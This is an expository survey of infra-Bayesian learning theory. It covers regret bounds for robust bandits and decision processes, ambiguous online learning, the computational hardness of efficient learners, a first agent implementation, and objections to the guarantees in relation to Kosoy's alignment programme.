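The bounds still separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones, if "learnable" means that some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times N^q with q less than 1. A class is unlearnable if its coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power, E2D learns the class, provided there is an estimator whose α and β both grow more slowly than N. RUE is such an estimator for finite classes and, with finitely many outcomes, for classes of finite dimension. Other classes need a different estimator, so a fast-shrinking coefficient alone does not show that they are learnable.

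### Linear bandits again

This theory is what reduces the factor D_Z² in Kosoy's bound for linear bandits to D_Z. For finitely many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy bound the fuzzy coefficient by

16 × (1/S + 1) × R × √(D_W D_Z) × ε ln(1/ε).

The cost of estimation is about D_Z ln N, which makes ε about √(D_Z/N) up to logarithms. Multiplying by N gives a regret of order

D_Z × (1/S + 1) × R × √(D_W N).

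One factor of √D_Z comes from the coefficient and the other from estimation. The new bound matches the best rate for ordinary linear bandits, but it still depends on S and R.

### Decision processes with states

E2D also covers problems in which actions have delayed effects. In a robust Markov decision process, an agent moves through a finite set of states in episodes of L steps. At each step, its state and action determine a credal set, from which nature picks the distribution of the reward and the next state. To fit this into the bandit model, Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one round, the agent's policy for the episode as the arm, and the resulting trajectory as the outcome.

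Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, had studied the same problem as a game against an opponent whose moves the agent cannot see. They first proved that meeting the hindsight standard there can take impractically many episodes. Their example works like a combination lock with L steps. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, and the right choice depends on a secret bit and on which of two states the agent is in. The opponent shuffles the states at random in every episode, so the states the agent visits reveal nothing about the bits, and only the final reward shows whether all L choices were right. Since the secret bits never change, one fixed policy makes every choice correctly in every episode. Finding that policy is as hard as finding the best of 2^L arms, and regret against it grows in proportion to the number of episodes N until N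 is of order 2^L, which is about a billion for 30 steps.

The maximin standard avoids the problem. The opponent could also have changed the secret bits every time, so that the agent could only guess. The game therefore guarantees the agent very little, and an agent that fails to open the lock has little maximin regret.

Tian and colleagues gave a computationally efficient algorithm whose regret against this standard grows like N^(2/3). It keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's value, runs an adversarial bandit algorithm in every state, and gives recent episodes extra weight. The bound does not depend on the number of moves available to the opponent.

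Appel and Kosoy reach √N, though without an efficient algorithm. The class of all robust decision processes has infinite dimension, so they replace each one with a simpler hypothesis that is true whenever the original is. For every step and state, the replacement recommends one action and gives a single inequality, a lower limit on the expected value of the reward plus some function of the next state. It predicts nothing about the other actions. An agent with low regret on these replacements also has low regret on the originals. The resulting bound is

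L × √(states³ × actions × N).

Tian and colleagues allow a total reward of up to L per episode, while Appel and Kosoy normalize it to about 1. On Appel and Kosoy's scale, Tian and colleagues' bound is L × (states × actions)^(1/3) × N^(2/3), where N is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller only when N exceeds states⁷ × actions, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

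### Predicting sets of labels

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy removes both rewards and probabilities. Each hypothesis assigns every instance a set of permitted labels. One example is the syntax of a programming language: after "2=" in a Python file, the next symbol has to be another "=", while after "2==" many symbols are possible. In each round the learner sees an instance and predicts a set of labels, and then an adversary reveals one label that the true hypothesis permits. The prediction is correct if

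revealed label ∈ predicted set ⊆ permitted set.

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake when it leaves out the revealed label and an underconfidence mistake when it includes a forbidden one. It may never detect an underconfidence mistake, because the adversary reveals only one permitted label at a time.

In classical online learning, where every instance has a single correct label, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning has exactly one more possibility, growth as √N, up to logarithmic factors.

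A finite class of k hypotheses allows at most k − 1 mistakes, however many rounds there are. For the class of all assignments of label sets to infinitely many instances, the adversary can force N mistakes in N rounds by presenting a new instance each round, because some hypothesis makes any prediction wrong.

For the √N rate, let the instances be the natural numbers and the labels 0 and 1. Hypothesis k permits only the label 1 at instance k, and both labels everywhere else. Over 10,000 rounds, the adversary shows each instance in turn up to 100 times. It gives the label 1 each time unless the learner narrows its prediction to {1}, in which case it gives a 0 and moves on to the next instance. The learner makes 100 overconfidence mistakes if it narrows its prediction at each of 100 instances, and 100 underconfidence mistakes if it predicts both labels 100 times at an instance where the true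 hypothesis permits only 1. A learner that waits for 100 ones at an instance before narrowing its prediction keeps the total to about 200 mistakes, so the adversary cannot do much better.

The general proof describes the adversary's strategies as trees, with a branch for each label it might reveal. Kosoy shows that any tree that forces m² mistakes can be trimmed to one that forces m mistakes within m² rounds. If there is no constant limit on the number of mistakes, the adversary can therefore always force about √N of them in N rounds, so the number can't grow more slowly than that, for example as ln N.

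For the upper bound, the learner gives each surviving hypothesis a weight that rises slightly whenever the learner's prediction would be a mistake if that hypothesis were true. It predicts every label permitted by hypotheses with a large enough share of the total weight. If the revealed label is outside the prediction, many hypotheses are eliminated, and if it is inside, only a small share of the weight can rise. The total weight therefore grows slowly, which limits how often the true hypothesis's weight can rise. For a finite class, the number of mistakes is at most of order √(N ln k), times a factor that depends on the label sets. The argument extends to infinite classes if the classical version of the problem, in which the learner sees the whole permitted set after each round, has a constant limit.

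All this assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true. Kosoy leaves open the case where none is, and reports that early attempts with classical methods failed. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, found an obstacle in a related problem, where the learner names a single label and is right if that label is in the permitted set. Their example has one instance, three labels and three hypotheses, each forbidding a different label. If one hypothesis is true, the learner can limit itself to one mistake. Without that assumption, a learner that sees one permitted label per round can have a regret of at least N/9. If it also learns whether its own answer was acceptable, regret falls to about √N. Kosoy's learner gets only the weaker feedback, but its standard of success is different, so the question remains open in Kosoy's setting.

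## Computational cost, a first implementation and the alignment programme

A regret bound is stated in terms of rounds of experience and doesn't limit how long the agent computes between them. The main theorems of 2024 and 2025 don't limit this time either. IUCB has to search all surviving hypotheses and all arms for the highest guarantee, and E2D has to find the best way of randomizing against every weighting of the hypotheses. In a review of the thesis, Kosoy wrote that linear robust bandits still lacked an efficient algorithm, probably only because nobody had got around to finding one.

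In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case and proved that several closely related cases are NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

### An efficient learner for one class

In Kosoy and Pathak's model of computation, a learner is a program that takes a description of the problem and the history so far, and returns the next arm. It counts as efficient if it meets two conditions:

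1. Its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of N and of the length of the description.
2. Its regret is at most a polynomial in the length of the description, times N^q for some fixed q below 1.

Without the second condition, any regret growing more slowly than N would be good enough, and a slow learner could play arbitrary arms until N was so large that its long calculation counted as short. The description must also give 1/S as a row of 1/S marks instead of in digits, so a small sine S makes the description longer and allows the learner more time and more regret.

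In the special case, the arms x fill a ball, the outcomes y fill another ball, and the reward r(x, y) = a·x + b·y is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of equations Cy + Bx + d = 0 that has a solution for every arm and a sine of at least S. Changing the arm changes only the term Bx + d and leaves C, the coefficients of the outcome, the same. The learner knows a and b but not B, C or d.

It never tries to work out the equations. It keeps a record of the average outcomes it has seen, in the form of an ellipsoid in the space of combined vectors (1, x, y). Let p(x, y) measure how unfamiliar a combination is, so that p is small when the combination resembles the recorded averages. The learner then works in blocks:

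1. Give each arm x the score min over y of [r(x, y) + √N × p(x, y)], and pick the arm with the highest score.
2. Pull that arm repeatedly, keeping the average ȳ of the outcomes.
3. End the block once n × p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is the number of pulls so far. Add the average to the record with weight n and start again.

The second term in the score makes the learner optimistic, because an arm scores badly only if a bad outcome would resemble what the learner has already seen. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, but that determinant can grow only polynomially in N, so there can be only a few blocks. With ten-dimensional arms and outcomes and a million rounds, there are at most about 360. Each block adds at most about 4√N to the regret, plus a loss of order 1/√N per round for what the learner still doesn't know.

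After rescaling both balls to radius 1, and writing q for one plus the two dimensions, the regret is at most of order

q × [1 + (1 + 1/S)² × ‖b‖² × (dimension of the outcomes)] × √N,

up to logarithms. The size parameter R has disappeared, but 1/S now enters squared.

Choosing the arm takes the most computation, because it means maximizing over arms a score that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. The result is a single maximization with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the problem has. Daniel Bienstock published a polynomial-time method for such problems in 2016. The method is approximate, but an error of 1/N in each of N rounds adds at most 1 to the total regret.

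Kosoy and Pathak's first version used blocks of fixed length and had a regret of order N^(2/3) over N rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to order √N. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

### Small changes that make learning hard

The efficient case has little room around it. In the table, a simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

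| Arms | Outcomes | Coefficients of the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | same for every arm | efficient, √N |
| simplex | ball | same for every arm | efficient, √N |
| ball | simplex | same for every arm | NP-hard |
| polytope, such as a cube | ball | same for every arm | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | vary with the arm | NP-hard |

A simplex of arms is easy to handle because only its corners matter, and there are few enough of them that a standard adversarial bandit algorithm can treat each one as a separate arm. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, which is too many to list when n is large.

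All three hardness proofs in the table concern planning, the task of finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known. An efficient learner would also give an efficient planner. The planner would simulate nature with the known hypothesis, let the learner play for long enough, and pick at random one of the arms it played. If the learner's average regret is small, that arm is probably close to the best one.

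For the simplex of outcomes, Kosoy and Pathak start from the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They build a hypothesis for which the best guaranteed reward is proportional to the square root of that number of links, so finding the best arm would also solve the network problem. This result matters because Kosoy's framework uses a simplex for every problem with finitely many outcomes. Not every such problem is necessarily hard, and the problem of the patient with three symptoms, for instance, might have an efficient algorithm.

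The last row of the table still falls within the framework of the thesis, which lets the equations depend on the arm in any continuous way. The proof uses equations that force some outcome coordinates to equal products of arm coordinates. Every arm then permits exactly one expected outcome, so nature has no choice. The difficulty therefore comes from the shape of the reward, and ordinary bandits with equally complicated rewards share it. Kosoy guessed that an efficient algorithm existed and only had to be written down. That is true in the special case, but it is false in general unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

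Easy planning isn't sufficient for efficient learning either. In a fourth construction, arms and hypotheses are both choices of k points out of n. The best arm under a hypothesis is the same k points, so planning is trivial. Nature shows the learner an entire network in every round, and the learner's reward is the share of pairs among its chosen points that are linked. If the network contains a group of k points that are all linked to each other, a low-regret learner has to find such a group, which is NP-hard. The learner has all the data it will ever get after one round, so the remaining difficulty is computational.

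Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether their methods could make E2D efficient, and which extra help, beyond a fast planner, would guarantee fast learning.

### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems without states. Fourteen participants in SPAR, an AI safety mentorship programme, wrote it with their mentor, Paul Rapoport, and released it in May 2026.

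The agent's beliefs are a finite list of entries, each with a probability distribution, a weight and an offset. A policy's value under an entry is the weight times the expected reward, plus the offset, and the agent picks the policy whose lowest value across the list is highest. When an observation rules out part of what might have happened, the agent moves the value it expected there into the offset. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. Updating never creates new extreme points, so the program has to store only the extreme points of the belief set. With a single entry, the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian, and it matched one exactly in four two-armed bandits.

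In one test, the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints. Some of these agents pull the first arm and do worse in their worst case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of a bad prior.

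A more demanding test has one arm that pays with probability 0.7 and one that pays with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not. The Bayesian agents either act greedily or use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. Regret is measured here against an agent that knows the true world.

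| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
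| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution helps when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, but it loses a lot of reward when the world is safe. The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each choice of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4. If so, a median of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm 99 times.

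Results like these can't confirm the regret theorems. In the first test, the agent knows the credal sets from the start, so it has nothing to learn and its maximin regret is zero from the first round. In the second, it takes the minimum over safe and risky worlds together. A learner with a regret bound for a class that contains "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses would have to do well under each, so it would have to learn when the world is safe. IUCB would try the higher-reward arm first and abandon it only after seeing evidence against it. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret remains linear in the number of rounds. Even a sublinear curve over a few simulated environments would be weak evidence for a claim about every hypothesis and every policy of nature.

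The remaining test is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent switches from two boxes to one at exactly that accuracy. Causal decision theory, which treats the contents as already fixed, always recommends both boxes, but evidential decision theory, like the agent, recommends one when the predictor is accurate enough. The agent receives the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the problem tests its planning but not its learning.

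### What the alignment programme asks of such theorems

The aim behind this work, set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove within a model that an AI design is aligned, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. The proof would be only as good as the model's assumptions, but a list of assumptions is easier to check than a chain of informal steps. Kosoy also doubts that experiments alone can show how a system will behave at new scales or in new situations.

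In Kosoy's account, an agent has learned a fact once its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a regret bound describes both what an agent can learn and how much data it needs. The designers of an AI meant to learn what people value have to know whether it can do so from a practical amount of evidence. Good average performance over imagined universes does not guarantee this in the actual universe.

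Kosoy regards the bandit thesis as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs hopelessly large amounts of data. Infra-Bayesian learning passed the test, since regret grows like √N, as in the classical theory. Kosoy leaves open whether algorithms for linear models, or their descendants, will have a place in the final theory. This assessment seems about right to me, because the result removes an obstacle to the programme and a negative answer would have been bad news for it.

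Several things still separate the theorems from that aim. The most serious is that a real agent gets only one run, whereas a bandit starts afresh every round and Appel and Kosoy's decision processes start afresh every episode. If the first action leads permanently to a good state or a bad one, and two hypotheses disagree about which action leads where, no agent can have low regret under both. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a satisfactory account of them. Ruling out traps helps, since Kosoy has proved that an agent can learn any class of finite-state hypotheses under which it can always get from each state to every other, whatever nature does. But learning may still be very slow, because the reward can depend on a long password, much as in the combination lock of Tian and colleagues.

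The theorems also use credal sets, while the full theory uses beliefs with weights and offsets, like those in the program of Aryal and colleagues. Kosoy lists extending the theorems to such beliefs as an open problem.

The bounds treat all hypotheses in a class alike and get worse as the class's dimension grows. A general agent would need an enormous class and a prior that favours simple hypotheses, so that it learns those first. Gelb notes that no agent can treat all environments as equally possible, so some preference of this kind is unavoidable.

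The bandit theorems assume that the reward r(x, y) is a known function of what the agent observes, so they don't address how an AI could represent and pursue goals that depend on things it never observes. A theory of alignment has to explain this, because people care about things they never observe, such as how many strangers have malaria.

### Objections to the guarantees

David Matolcsi, who studied the theory on a research scholarship, accepted its motivation but found its guarantees "pretty weak". Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives examples of how an agent can satisfy a regret bound and still behave foolishly.

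In one simple example, an agent earns 0.8 in each round if a light is green instead of red, plus 0.2 if it presses the left of two buttons. The buttons don't affect the light. The agent presses the right button as long as the light strictly alternates between green and red, and switches permanently to the left one if the pattern breaks. If the light always alternates, the agent earns 0.4 per round on average when it could have earned 0.6. But the only bandit hypothesis true of this light permits either colour in any round and guarantees just 0.2, so the agent has no maximin regret. Under the other hypotheses, long alternation is either very unlikely or brings the agent so much reward that the wasted button presses don't matter.

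Richer hypotheses remove some of these flaws. For example, suppose the light is green only in rounds whose number is divisible by a square larger than 1, about 39% of rounds. No exact finite-state model produces this pattern, but a partial hypothesis can require green in rounds divisible by 4 or 9, a third of the total, and leave the other rounds unconstrained. This hypothesis guarantees about 0.47 per round. An agent that pressed the wrong button throughout this pattern would earn only 0.31, so a good regret bound for a class containing the hypothesis rules out that mistake. Matolcsi considers this a real advance on classical theory, but doubts that a realistic agent could use a class rich enough to cover most such cases.

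Matolcsi illustrates the worry with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. The agent expects everything it can't model to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops and it finds a coin, it is doing better than its hypotheses guarantee, so it could touch the stove without violating the regret bound. One proposed remedy is a hypothesis that limits the average harm from everything unmodelled. Matolcsi objects that an average over a fixed number of rounds fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, while an average over the agent's whole life could take half that life to test.

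Kosoy replied that touching the stove can be exploration, which any learner needs, and that a natural algorithm would do it only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring the stove. Kosoy then proposed a stricter standard, under which the agent must converge to a policy that stays optimal when the environment is slightly noisy. Kosoy withdrew it after noticing that two hypotheses can both be true but share no optimal policy, and tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be justified in deciding that it has finished exploring the stove.

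Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can cover a rich class of hypotheses and still be tractable, and cites the broad abilities of deep learning as evidence that simple algorithms can exploit such a prior.

The later theorems answer part of this. They give rates and explicit algorithms instead of only showing learnability, and IUCB has no arbitrary trigger like the alternating light, since it pulls an arm only when a surviving hypothesis makes that arm the best. They don't answer the main objection, because any bound on maximin regret allows an agent to fall back to what its best true hypothesis guarantees. The work on computation provides one small example in support of Kosoy's assumption about tractable priors, among many hard cases.

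Another objection is that the theory restricts what an agent can value. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that regard themselves as part of the physical universe, an agent can act only as if no event had negative value. This conflicts with the intuition that creating people who suffer is actively bad. Matolcsi's *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, the same restriction follows from infra-Bayesianism in general. The bandit theorems allow negative rewards, but they can't settle this dispute because regret depends only on differences between rewards. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would make them all positive and leave each bound unchanged.
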